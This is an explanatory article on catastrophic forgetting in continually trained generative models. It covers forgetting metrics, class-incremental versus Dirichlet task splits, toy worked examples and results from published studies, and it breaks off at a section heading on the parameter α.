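# Catastrophic forgetting in continually trained generative models, tested with class-incremental and Dirichlet task splits

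## What it means for a generative model to forget

Catastrophic forgetting is a neural network's sharp loss of what it learned from earlier data after it trains on later data. A generative model is a network that produces new images, text or measurements resembling its training examples. When it forgets, it stops producing the kinds of data it was trained on first. For example, an image generator trained on shoes and then on coats alone ends up producing only coats.

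The problem arises wherever data come in portions. At CERN, physicists use generative models to speed up the simulation of particle collisions. Deja, Wawrzyński and colleagues (2021) note in *Multiband VAE* that the data there come from consecutive collection periods, which often differ considerably. If the physicists update the model only on data from the newest period, its output drifts away from the data of all the earlier ones.

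### What a generator learns

A generative model learns a probability distribution over data, usually written p(x). For photographs of faces, p(x) is high for arrangements of pixels that look like a face and nearly zero for static. Because nobody can write such a distribution down, the model approximates it from examples, and a user draws samples from the approximation. Three families of model recur in the research on forgetting, and they learn p(x) in different ways.

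A variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, consists of two networks. The encoder turns an example x into a range of plausible short codes z, and the decoder turns a code back into data. The probability of x under the model is an average over every possible code, p(x) = ∫ p(x | z) p(z) dz, which is usually too expensive to compute. Training therefore raises a lower bound on it, which *Towards a Neural Statistician* (2016) states compactly:

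log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution over codes for x. The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the example from its code. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q(z | x) is from a simple fixed distribution p(z), usually a standard normal. Because the second term keeps the codes close to p(z), the trained model can generate new examples without the encoder by decoding codes drawn from p(z).

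Generative adversarial networks (GANs) also use two networks, but train them against each other. The generator turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator receives real and generated samples and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to separate real samples from generated ones and adjusting the generator to raise the discriminator's error. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) and showed that, with unlimited capacity, the game reaches its optimum exactly when the generator's distribution equals that of the data. The generator represents its distribution only implicitly, so one can sample from a GAN but cannot use it to compute the probability of a given picture.

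Diffusion models learn to undo noise. *Exploring Continual Learning of Diffusion Models* (Zając, Deja and colleagues, 2023) describes how a fixed process adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image at each step until, after perhaps a thousand steps, only noise remains. During training, the network receives a random image with the noise of a randomly chosen step, and the loss is the squared difference between the noise it predicts and the noise that was added. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a portion at each step.

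These models all forget because they store their distributions in shared weights and train on a loss averaged over whatever data are available at the time.

### Catastrophic forgetting and where the idea came from

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of datasets, called tasks, with little or no access to the earlier ones. For a generator, the tasks can all have the same purpose and differ only in content. For example, the first might contain handwritten zeros and ones, and the second twos and threes. Often the model also receives the task's number, called the task index, as an extra input, so that a user can request output from a particular task.

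Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen introduced catastrophic forgetting to the literature in 1989 with an experiment on arithmetic. They trained a small network on 17 addition facts involving the number one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 facts involving the number two. According to French's (1999) review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. They fell to 1% after five more trials and to zero by the fifteenth.

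Some forgetting was expected, because training on new data changes the weights that produced the old answers. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had speculated in 1986 that the many small changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older material, but this turned out to be wrong. McCloskey and Cohen chose the word "catastrophic" because people forget much more gently. They compared this forgetting with a 1959 experiment in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (dax with regal, for example) and then had to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. The participants' memory of the first list faded gradually.

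A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same thing in networks trained on items one after another and then tested on recognising them. Training on new items rapidly wiped out well-learned old ones. He also found that the networks did not reliably get better at telling studied items from unstudied ones as learning went on, and sometimes got worse.

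French attributes catastrophic forgetting to the same property that makes neural networks useful, which is that a single set of weights serves every input. What the network learns from one example carries over to similar ones, but changing the weights for new examples also disturbs what it learned from old ones. The weights can be pictured as a point on a landscape. Training on the first task moves the point to a place that suits that task, and training on the second moves it to a place that suits the second. If the landscape were smooth, a short move would do little harm to performance on the first task. Catastrophic forgetting suggested that the landscape has cliffs, where even a short move can do a lot of harm.

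Van de Ven and colleagues point out that a network that forgets the first of two tasks when trained on them in sequence can learn both when their examples are mixed together. Some set of weights therefore works for both tasks, but sequential training ends at different weights. This makes limited capacity a poor explanation for forgetting.

A model that fails a test on an old task may still retain some of what it learned. One early group measured how long a network took to relearn old material, and found that a network that no longer gave any correct answers could often recover them very quickly. Later work found cases where it could not. When researchers say that a model has forgotten, they nearly always mean that its performance on the old task has dropped, which doesn't show how much of the old learning remains in the weights.

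Forgetting is one side of the stability–plasticity problem. A system has to change enough to learn new data, but not so much that it loses the old. A network whose weights never change forgets nothing because it never learns, so a score that measures only forgetting would rate it as perfect.

### Lost accuracy and lost variety

Most research on forgetting has dealt with classifiers, which learn p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an input x. *Continual Learning for Generative AI*, a survey by Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2025), describes forgetting in classifiers mainly as a drift of the boundaries between classes. This is easy to detect, because if the network labels a picture of a shoe from earlier training as "coat", that counts as an error.

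A generator models the distribution p(x) rather than giving one right answer to a question, so forgetting means that some region of p(x) has lost its probability. Each sample may still be flawless. A generator that has lost shoes still produces excellent coats, and someone who looks at one coat, or ten, cannot tell that anything is wrong. The fault only shows in the full set of samples, where shoes are missing. Deja and colleagues accordingly describe forgetting in generative models as a limited distribution of generated examples.

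Zając and colleagues observed forgetting in a diffusion model. They used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a counterpart with items of clothing, and divided each dataset's ten classes into five tasks of two classes each. When they simply trained on one task after another, the model ended up producing only images resembling the classes of the last task, even though it received the task index as an input. A request for an image from task 1 therefore produced one resembling task 5.

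To call a gap in a model's samples forgetting, one needs to know that the model could fill it earlier. A narrow range of samples is not enough evidence, because GANs can suffer from mode collapse even when the full dataset is available throughout training. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) describes mode collapse as the generator producing a few prototypes and losing the variety of the real data.

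### A model with one weight

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model so small that one can follow it by hand. Suppose the data are single numbers in two equal clusters, one around −5 and one around +5, each a Gaussian (a bell curve) with variance 1. The model is a mixture of exactly those two Gaussians, both fixed in place. The only thing it can learn is the mixing weight w, the share of samples that come from the cluster at −5:

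p(x) = w · N(x; −5, 1) + (1 − w) · N(x; +5, 1)

Training minimises the average of −log p(x) over the data. The clusters lie so far apart that each data point in practice belongs to one of them. (At x = 5 the bell curve centred on −5 is lower than the other by a factor of about e⁵⁰.) With both clusters in the training data, the loss is therefore, up to a constant,

−½ log w − ½ log(1 − w)

and this is smallest at w = 0.5. Joint training, which means training on all the data at once, gives the right answer.

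If we now remove the first cluster and continue training on the second, the log w term disappears and the loss becomes −log(1 − w), which falls to zero as w does. To keep w between 0 and 1, we write it as w = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) and apply gradient descent to a. The slope of the loss with respect to a is w, so each step lowers a by the step size times w. With a step size of 1, starting from w = 0.5, the first three steps reduce w to 0.38, 0.29 and 0.24. After a hundred steps, w is about 0.01, and the model produces a number near −5 about once in a hundred samples.

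The model can still represent both clusters exactly as well as before, and no data point contradicts the first one. But placing probability at −5 no longer lowers the loss, and since the shares must add up to one, any probability the model keeps there is probability it fails to place at +5.

The toy example is also a mild case, because the component at −5 is unchanged. If training returns to the mixed data, w rises from 0.01 to about a third in ten steps and to 0.49 in twenty. In a real network, the components are not fixed. The weights used to draw a shoe also help to draw a coat, so training on coats can make the network draw shoes worse as well as less often.

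### Scoring the samples

To put a number on forgetting one needs a score for how well a generator reproduces a task. The probability a model assigns to old data looks like the natural choice, but such likelihood scores can miss forgetting, and researchers mostly compare samples instead. The usual yardstick is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of Heusel and colleagues. Real and generated images both go through Inception-v3, an image classifier with its training already complete, and one records the activations of a late layer in place of the pixels. Each set then shrinks to a mean and a covariance, as if it were one Gaussian cloud, and the FID is the distance between the two clouds:

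FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2√(CC′))

where m and C are the mean and covariance of the generated set, m′ and C′ those of the real set, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Zero means that means and covariances agree, and lower is better. Heusel and colleagues generated 50,000 images for each measurement, and found that the score rose steadily as they added noise, blur or foreign pictures to a set of faces.

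The formula also works on plain numbers, so we can apply it to the two clusters. The full data have mean 0 and variance 26. A model that has lost the first cluster entirely has mean 5 and variance 1, so its distance from the full data is 25 + (1 + 26 − 2√26), or about 41.8. The jointly trained model has a distance of 0, so the measure detects the forgetting.

The same example also shows two of the distance's limitations. The distance is again 41.8 when the data contain only the cluster at +5 and the model wrongly produces both, so it doesn't distinguish losing a cluster from adding one. When the data contain both clusters and the model is one broad bell curve with mean 0 and variance 26, the distance is exactly zero, although about 60% of the model's samples lie more than two units from both centres, compared with only about 5% of the real data.

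Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, compared two GANs trained on MNIST with nearly equal FIDs, 32 and 29. One produced realistic images of only some of the ten digits. The other seemed to cover all ten but produced poor images. The difference between missing classes and poor image quality is the one that matters for research on forgetting, and a single number can't show it.

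Sajjadi and colleagues therefore split the comparison in two. Precision is how much of the model's output the real data could have produced, and recall is how much of the real data the model could have produced. Formally, a model distribution Q has precision α at recall β with respect to the data distribution P if the two share a common part μ such that

P = βμ + (1 − β)ν and Q = αμ + (1 − α)ν′

with ν the part of the data that the model misses and ν′ the part of the output that does not belong. If the data have two equal clusters and the model captures one, precision is 1 and recall is at most 0.5. With the roles swapped the figures swap as well, so the two cases that tied at 41.8 come apart.

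Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019) describe a simpler method in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*. They use a classifier to turn the images into feature vectors, then draw a sphere around each real image that reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. Together the spheres approximate the region that real images occupy, and precision is the fraction of generated images that fall inside it. Recall is the fraction of real images that fall inside spheres drawn in the same way around the generated images. Applied to StyleGAN, a generator of faces, the method distinguished a version with good images and moderate variety from one whose images were nearly all poor, even though their FIDs were almost equal.

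When a model forgets how to generate some kinds of images, its recall over the whole dataset falls. When its images become blurrier in general, its precision falls. These two forms of forgetting are harder to tell apart when each task is evaluated separately. A model that generates task 5 images when it should generate task 1 images has low precision and low recall on task 1, because its output doesn't belong to that task and doesn't cover the task's real images.

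FIDs from different papers are rarely comparable. For simple datasets, Deja and colleagues replace Inception with a small classifier trained on the dataset being tested, which changes the scale of the scores. Small differences may not be meaningful even within one paper. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that StyleGAN's FID changed by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations.

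### Two figures for a sequence of tasks

A sequence of N tasks yields a whole grid of scores. Write m(i, j) for the score on task i after training on task j. Zając and colleagues condense the grid into two figures:

final average = the mean over all tasks i of m(i, N)

forgetting = the mean over all tasks i of m(i, N) − m(i, i)

The final average measures how good the model is at the end of training. Forgetting is the average change in each task's score from just after the model learned the task to the end of training. With FID, where lower is better, a positive value means the samples got worse. The last task always contributes zero because the model has had no time to forget it, so some researchers leave it out and divide by N − 1. The survey by Guo and colleagues also lists a stricter variant, which measures how much worse the final score on a task is than the best score the model ever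 had on it.

Either figure can mislead on its own. The table below gives invented FIDs for three models trained on three tasks in sequence. Each cell shows the FID just after the model learned the task, then the FID at the end of training.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Final average | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 10 → 10 | 90 → 90 | 110 → 110 | 70 | 0 |
| Overwriting | 10 → 120 | 10 → 80 | 10 → 10 | 70 | 60 |
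| Balanced | 10 → 40 | 12 → 30 | 14 → 14 | 28 | 16 |

The rigid model has a perfect forgetting score because it barely learned tasks 2 and 3, so it had little from them to forget. It ranks above the balanced model if forgetting is the only measure, even though the balanced model is far more useful. If the final average is the only measure, it ties with the overwriting model, which learns new tasks but forgets earlier ones.

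A model can have a low forgetting score because it learned little in the first place. On Fashion-MNIST, Zając and colleagues tested a simple penalty, called L2, on moving any weight away from its earlier value. The forgetting score was −1.8, slightly better than no forgetting, but the final average FID was 95. Plain sequential training had a forgetting score of 95 and a final average FID of 108. Subtracting forgetting from the final average gives the mean FID just after learning each task, which was about 97 with the penalty and about 13 without it, so the penalised model had hardly learned the later tasks.

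### Transfer between tasks

Forgetting is one harmful effect that learning a task can have on others. Backward transfer is the effect of later tasks on an earlier one, and forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on a later one. Positive transfer in either direction means that one task helps another. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, gave the definitions that most later work cites. For classifiers, they define backward transfer as the final accuracy on each earlier task minus the accuracy just after learning it, averaged over those tasks. This is the forgetting formula on a scale where higher is better, and they note that forgetting is large negative backward transfer. A negative forgetting score in FID is therefore positive backward transfer, though the −1.8 above shows that such a score can mean little.

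Forward transfer is harder to define. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato take the accuracy on a task just before the model trains on it and subtract the accuracy of an untrained network. This measures success on a task the model has not yet seen, and they expected little of it when the only description of the task is its number. The problem is the same or worse for a generator, since the index "4" gives no information about what task 4 looks like. *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead takes the accuracy on a task just after learning it and subtracts the accuracy of a separate model trained on that task alone. By this measure, the paper's method gained about 6 percentage points on a benchmark of small photographs. The second definition suits generators better and matches Deja and colleagues' description of forward transfer as higher performance on a new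 task thanks to knowledge already in the model.

The amount of transfer possible between tasks depends on how much they have in common, which depends on how the researcher splits the dataset.

### Joint training and the two main remedies

Joint training is the reference for the best achievable result because it removes the task sequence. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato compared joint and sequential training on 20 tasks, each consisting of handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. A plain classifier trained on the tasks in order, with one pass over each, reached an average accuracy of 0.53, while the same classifier trained on shuffled data from all the tasks reached 0.83. With five passes, the shuffled version rose to 0.89 and the sequential one fell to 0.43. The sequential classifier's backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones, worsened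 from −0.08 to −0.40, so training longer on each task increased forgetting of the earlier ones.

Joint training would prevent forgetting, but it requires keeping all the old data, which isn't always possible. Guo and colleagues give storage costs and data privacy as the usual reasons. Joint training is also expensive. Van de Ven and colleagues report that practitioners in industry tend to retrain the whole network from scratch periodically, because continuing to train an existing network often gives unsatisfactory results, even with old and new data together.

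Two kinds of methods are meant to approach the results of joint training without keeping all the earlier data and retraining on it. Regularisation adds a penalty to the loss for changing the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Replay mixes examples of the earlier tasks into the new training data, either real ones from a small store or synthetic ones generated by a frozen copy of the model.

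## Class-incremental splits and why they are an easy test for generators

The most common test of forgetting uses an ordinary labelled dataset split by class. MNIST has 60,000 training images, about 6,000 of each digit. A class-incremental split, the kind that Zając and colleagues used, divides these images into five tasks of two digits each, from zeros and ones up to eights and nines. All the images of a digit go to the same task, so the tasks share no classes. Researchers split CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, in the same way. A generator can train without the labels, in which case they are used only to split the data.

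Class-incremental splits came from research on classifiers and are a very hard test for them. They are much easier for generators because the two kinds of model have to do different tasks after training.

### Three scenarios for a classifier

The same split can pose different problems for a classifier. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, noted that some methods did well in one paper and failed badly in another, and found that much depended on whether the network is told, at test time, which task an image comes from. They distinguished three scenarios and ran the same split of MNIST under each. The table gives the average accuracy of a plain classifier after sequential training and after joint training.

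| Scenario | Question for the classifier | Guessing | Sequential | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | This is a 0 or a 1. Which is it? | 50% | 87.2% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Is this the first or the second digit of its pair, whichever pair that is? | 50% | 59.2% | 98.4% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits is this? | 10% | 19.9% | 97.9% |

*Three types of incremental learning* (Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022) describes the scenarios as functions. Let x be the image, c its task and y its label within that task (first or second digit). A task-incremental classifier learns (x, c) → y, a domain-incremental one learns x → y, and a class-incremental one learns x → (c, y). The class-incremental classifier must therefore infer the task, which the task-incremental one receives as an input.

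The 19.9% in the last row is almost exactly the accuracy of a network that gets the last two digits right and every other image wrong. The loss function causes this. A classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. Training minimises −log p(y), where y is the correct class, and the slope of this loss with respect to the score of any other class equals that class's probability. Since the slope is always positive, every training step on twos and threes pushes down the scores for zeros and ones, and no image in the batch pushes them back up. The mixing weight w in the model of two clusters shrank for the same reason. This does much less harm in the task-incremental scenario, because the network only compares the two scores for the task in question.

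Even a network that forgot nothing could learn to tell 0 from 1 and 2 from 3 without any practice in telling 1 from 2, because it never trained on both at once. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suspect that this is why penalties on changing the weights fail in this scenario, since they preserve the old distinctions but provide no comparison between old and new classes. *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers generally consider class-incremental learning the hardest of the three scenarios.

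A generative classifier avoids the problem by training a separate generative model for each digit and assigning a test image to the digit whose model fits it best. Each model trains on only one digit, so adding a new digit doesn't change the older models. Learning p(x) one class at a time in this way removes most of the difficulty. In the 2022 comparison by van de Ven and colleagues, this method reached 93.8% accuracy on split MNIST in the class-incremental scenario without stored images or replay, although it used up to three times as many parameters as some of the other methods.

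### Why the task index costs a generator nothing

Deja and colleagues argue in *Multiband VAE* that separating the classes, which makes the problem hardest for classifiers, greatly simplifies it for generators. They reason that a generator can use the task index freely. For a classifier, the task index is determined by the image it is given, and a classifier that needs this index is of little use if the user doesn't know it.

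A generator receives no such image. The user wants a sample that resembles any of the data so far, so they can draw the task index at random from the tasks the model has already trained on, just as they draw the noise that the decoder turns into a picture. A generator that needs a task index is therefore just as general as one that does not.

With disjoint classes, the task index is also very informative. Identifying one of ten equally common digits takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, and the index of a two-digit task provides log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If each task holds a single digit, the index is the class label. If every task held the same mixture of all ten digits, the index would give no information about the digit. Deja and colleagues write that on a class-incremental split the index "imperceptibly" turns the model into a conditional one, which generates a requested kind of image. Other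 researchers had supplied the label openly, as in *Continual Learning in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), which gave a GAN the class label as an input while new digits arrived over time.

An informative index lets the model keep its tasks apart. A VAE can place the codes for zeros and ones in one region of its latent space (the space of codes z) and those for twos and threes in another. Deja and colleagues call this partitioning the simplest way to stop tasks from interfering with one another, but warn that it limits how much the tasks can share. Tasks in a class-incremental split have comparatively little to share. *Adapt & Align* (Deja, Cywiński and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up to the same work, describes the class-incremental setting as very difficult for classifiers but simpler for generators, which can learn a separate representation for each task.

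### One model for each task

The most extreme form of separation is a different model for every task. Suppose task i has n_i examples, drawn from a distribution p_i(x), and the tasks have n examples in total. The distribution of all the data is a weighted sum:

p(x) = Σ π_i p_i(x), with π_i = n_i / n

Now train a model q_i on task i alone and freeze it. To generate a sample, pick a task i with probability π_i and draw from q_i. The samples then follow

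q(x) = Σ π_i q_i(x)

Because q_i never changes after its own task, its score at the end of the sequence, m(i, N), equals its score just after training, m(i, i). Forgetting is exactly zero. Combining the models adds no error either, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence satisfies

KL(p ‖ q) ≤ Σ π_i KL(p_i ‖ q_i)

In words, the combined model is no further from the full data than the separate models are, on average, from their own tasks.

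In the example with two clusters, training on the second cluster alone drove the mixing weight w towards zero. With one model per cluster, w is no longer something to learn by gradient descent. It is n₁/n, a ratio of two counts, and training on the second cluster does nothing to the first count except add to the total. (Multiband VAE draws the index uniformly, which suits split MNIST because its tasks are nearly equal in size. For uneven tasks one would have to keep the counts.)

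The method also works with real networks. In *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning* (2018), Lesort, Caselles-Dupré and colleagues divided MNIST and Fashion-MNIST into ten tasks of one class each. They scored a generator by training a classifier on its samples and measuring that classifier's accuracy on real images. Ten separate VAEs scored 97.8% on MNIST and 78.6% on Fashion-MNIST, against 96.9% and 80.2% for one VAE trained on all the data. Separate GANs scored 94.5% and 77.9%, against 97.1% and 83.3% for a joint GAN, but their scores varied so much from run to run that the gaps are hard to interpret.

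A generator can get a perfect forgetting score on a class-incremental split without any continual learning method, if there is room to store a model for each task. Van de Ven and colleagues make the same point about task-incremental classifiers. They write that using a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, so the real challenge is to share what the tasks have in common.

### What changes when tasks overlap

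This derivation does not require the tasks to have different classes. If all ten digits appear in every task, the weighted sum is still correct, the inequality still holds and the frozen models still forget nothing, so forgetting can be avoided without disjoint classes.

When tasks share classes, a separate model for each task gets fewer examples of each shared class than a joint model does. If the 6,000 threes in MNIST are spread evenly over ten tasks, a joint model learns to draw a three from all 6,000, but each separate model has only 600, and the threes in later tasks do not improve the earlier models. On a class-incremental split, a single task holds all 6,000, so its model learns from all of them. Separate models don't forget earlier tasks, but when tasks overlap they lose the benefit of shared data. Deja and colleagues measured such a loss on photographs of faces.

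A class-incremental split is easy because a model loses very little by keeping the tasks apart. It does lose something, since a three and an eight share curves even if they never appear in the same task. Van de Ven and colleagues found a small benefit from sharing when they split CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, into ten tasks with no classes in common. When the classifiers were given the task, separate networks scored 76.8%. Only two of the eight other continual-learning methods did better, and the best reached 79.1%. The separate networks divided a fixed number of parameters among themselves, so some of that gap may come from their smaller size.

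### How easy the test really is

The test is easy in the sense that a simple solution exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it. Zając and colleagues gave their diffusion model the task index, and it still generated only the last task's classes. Lesort and colleagues saw the same with GANs and VAEs that received the class label. After plain sequential training on ten tasks of one digit each, these models scored about 12%, close to the roughly 10% expected of a model that can generate only one digit.

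Giving the network a label doesn't stop it from forgetting the old digits, because the label enters only at the input. The label is usually a list of ten numbers, with a 1 for the requested digit and 0 for the rest. While the network trains on twos, the entry for zeros is always 0, so the weights attached to that entry get no gradient and can stay the same. But all digits share the later layers, and training on twos changes those. When the network is then asked for a zero, the input weights for zeros are intact, but the later layers have learned to draw a two.

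Some models, including CURL and Lifelong-VAE, which Deja and colleagues tested, do not use the task index to control what they generate. CURL also has to infer the task. The argument from the index does not apply to such models, and they have to keep the classes apart in some other way. The same is true if the data change gradually, because without a boundary between tasks there is no task number to record.

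Class-incremental splits can still be hard when the images themselves are difficult to generate. On CIFAR-10, Lesort and colleagues tried plain sequential training, two replay methods and a separate GAN for each class. The separate GANs' images looked satisfactory, but none of the four approaches produced samples good enough to train an accurate classifier. The separate GANs had no earlier classes to forget, so part of the problem was that 2018 GANs generated such photographs poorly.

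### Rebuilding an image and generating one

Some researchers have suggested that certain networks hardly forget at all. In *The Surprising Positive Knowledge Transfer in Continual 3D Object Shape Reconstruction*, Thai, Stojanov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to reconstruct an object's 3D shape from a picture, a depth map or a set of points. The networks learned 55 object categories, five new ones at a time, with no replay and no penalty on changing weights. Accuracy on the categories seen so far held steady or rose. The same was true of predicting depth and of image autoencoding, in which a network compresses an image and rebuilds it.

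The paper concludes that these tasks do not suffer from catastrophic forgetting, but its figures are more mixed. In a further test with 13 categories arriving one at a time, backward transfer was close to zero for predicting an object's outline, but between −0.12 and −0.22 for 3D shape, on a scale where accuracy runs from 0 to 1. The models therefore did forget some of what they had learned about 3D shape, though less severely than a classifier, whose accuracy collapses. Thai and colleagues propose that models forget less when the distribution of correct outputs changes less from one category to the next. The ranking of their four tasks fits this, although two of them had nearly identical distances between output distributions (0.075 and 0.076) and very different backward transfer (−0.003 and −0.123).

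Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021), in *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, looked for the cause in the networks' internal representations. They trained a classifier, an autoencoder and a VAE, with the same architecture except for the output layer, on class-incremental splits of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. After each task, they trained a linear classifier to distinguish that task's two classes using the activations in the last layer before the output. They froze this linear classifier so any later drop in its accuracy had to come from changes in the network.

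The network trained as a classifier fell towards chance accuracy on old tasks. Accuracy for the autoencoder and the VAE stayed stable on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, averaging above 90%. On CIFAR-10, the autoencoder's representations lost considerable accuracy, while the VAE's lost the least.

In a second experiment, Masarczyk and colleagues stopped training after the first task, which had only two classes, and tested how useful the network's features were for the whole dataset. The table shows how accurately a linear classifier sorted all ten classes using those features.

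| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 31.4% | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Autoencoder | 82.9% | 74.6% | 44.4% |
| VAE | 58.6% | 61.1% | 37.4% |

Their explanation is that a classifier keeps only the features that separate the classes it is training on, whereas reconstructing an image requires general features that remain useful for later classes. While the autoencoder and VAE trained on the first task, their reconstruction error on images from the other four tasks also fell. However, the choice of layer probably makes these two models look better than they are, because a single linear step turns that layer's activations into the output image, so the activations contain much of the image itself.

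Masarczyk and colleagues use "generative" for internal representations and for rebuilding images, and they did not test samples drawn from the models. This matters because a network that rebuilds an image receives that image as input, so it can copy a shoe no matter how rarely it would generate one unprompted. In the two-cluster model, w alone determines how often the model generates a point near −5, but it has no effect on rebuilding one.

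A VAE can therefore stop generating shoes even if it keeps good features for them. Training on coats alone changes the network so that codes drawn from p(z) decode to coats. The VAEs that Lesort and colleagues trained sequentially ended up generating only the last class, although each of their tasks had one class instead of two. Thai and colleagues also note that earlier work on continual image generation had reported forgetting comparable to that of classifiers.

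Masarczyk and colleagues suggest that their results could make generative replay more robust to forgetting, or even immune to it. Their experiments don't support the claim of immunity, because replay relies on the samples a model generates for old tasks, and a model can stop generating those samples while the features remain.

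## Dirichlet splits and the reuse of earlier data

A test of whether a generator can reuse what it has learned needs tasks that have something in common. A Dirichlet split gives each task its own random mixture of the same classes. On MNIST, the first task might be mostly threes with some sevens, the second sevens and ones, and the third mostly threes again. Deja and colleagues proposed such splits for generators in *Multiband VAE*, taking the idea from federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train a shared model without handing over their data.

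### What "non-i.i.d." means

Researchers often call Dirichlet splits "non-i.i.d.". Data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) when every example comes from the same distribution, regardless of the earlier examples. In a shuffled copy of MNIST, about one image in ten is a three, both early and late in training. Ordinary training assumes i.i.d. data, and continual learning violates that assumption, as Cossu, Graffieti and colleagues note in *Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021). Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues describe tasks as "locally IID" in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (2024). The examples within a task come from one distribution, but that distribution changes between tasks.

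Class-incremental splits are therefore also non-i.i.d., in an extreme form. A Dirichlet split changes the distribution between tasks too, but classes can reappear in later tasks, and a single parameter controls how similar the tasks are.

### Drawing the class proportions

Let p be the list of class proportions in the whole dataset, which for MNIST is roughly 0.1 for each digit. For each task, the researcher draws a new list of proportions

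q ~ Dir(αp)

and fills the task with examples in those proportions. If q gives threes a share of 0.6 and the task holds 6,000 images, about 3,600 of them are threes.

Dir stands for the Dirichlet distribution, which produces lists of positive numbers that add up to one. *FeDeRA* (2024), a paper on training language models across devices, gives its density, which is proportional to

q₁^(αp₁ − 1) · q₂^(αp₂ − 1) · … · q_K^(αp_K − 1)

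for K classes. The average draw is p for every value of the concentration parameter α, which only sets how far single draws stray from p. With ten equal classes and α = 1, each exponent is −0.9. The density then rises steeply as any share approaches zero, so most draws leave most classes nearly empty. At α = 10 the exponents are zero and every mixture is equally likely. At α = 100 they are 9, and the draws stay close to equal shares.

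The formula comes from Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*. Earlier work had used a Dirichlet distribution with the parameter α fixed at 0.5, but they tested eight values. For each value, they divided the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 among 100 simulated devices, 500 images each. The accuracy of the jointly trained classifier changed most at low α, where each device came close to holding a single class.

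The effect of α is easiest to see by filling a task one image at a time. Suppose the task already holds n images, of which n_i belong to class i. If we know these images but not q, the next image belongs to class i with probability

(αp_i + n_i) / (α + n)

The parameter α thus acts like a number of imaginary images, in the overall class proportions, placed in each task before any real ones. As α approaches zero, the class of the first real image determines the class of every other image in the task. As α approaches infinity, the imaginary images outnumber the real ones and every task has the same class mixture as the whole dataset, so training on one task after another resembles ordinary training on shuffled data.

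At the lower limit, each task has a single class, but the split is not class-incremental because each task's class is drawn independently, so two tasks can have the same one. With ten tasks and ten digits, any given digit has a 35% chance of never appearing.

### How much the tasks overlap

Pick two images from the same task. The chance that they show the same digit follows from the formula above with n = 1. For ten equal classes it is

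(α/10 + 1) / (α + 1)

This is also the expected sum of the squared proportions, Σq_i². For a task with k equally common classes, the sum is 1/k, so its inverse serves as an effective number of classes.

If we pick one image from each of two tasks, the chance that they share a class is Σq_i q′_i. Because the lists q and q′ are independent, the expected value of this chance is Σp_i², which is 0.1 whatever α is. Raising α therefore brings the chances of a match between tasks and within a task closer together only by lowering the chance within a task. The last column of the table divides the chance between tasks by the chance within one.

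| Split of ten equal classes | Same class, same task | Effective classes per task | Same class, different tasks | Relative overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-incremental, two per task | 0.50 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Dirichlet, α = 10 | 0.18 | 5.5 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Dirichlet, α = 100 | 0.11 | 9.2 | 0.1 | 0.92 |

A Dirichlet task at α = 1 is about as narrow as a class-incremental task with two digits. The main difference is that its classes can return in later tasks. A measure that compares each task only with the whole dataset mostly doesn't capture this difference. *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020) uses such a measure, the sum of the absolute differences between q and p, which ranges from 0 to 2. With ten classes of equal size, a class-incremental task scores 1.6 and a Dirichlet task at α = 1 averages 1.4.

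Individual tasks are also more uneven than the averages suggest. At α = 1, a given digit makes up less than 1% of a task about 62% of the time, so it reaches 1% in about four tasks out of ten. After five tasks, about nine digits in ten have reached 1% at least once, so the second half of a ten-task sequence consists mainly of familiar digits in new mixtures.

### Two meanings of α

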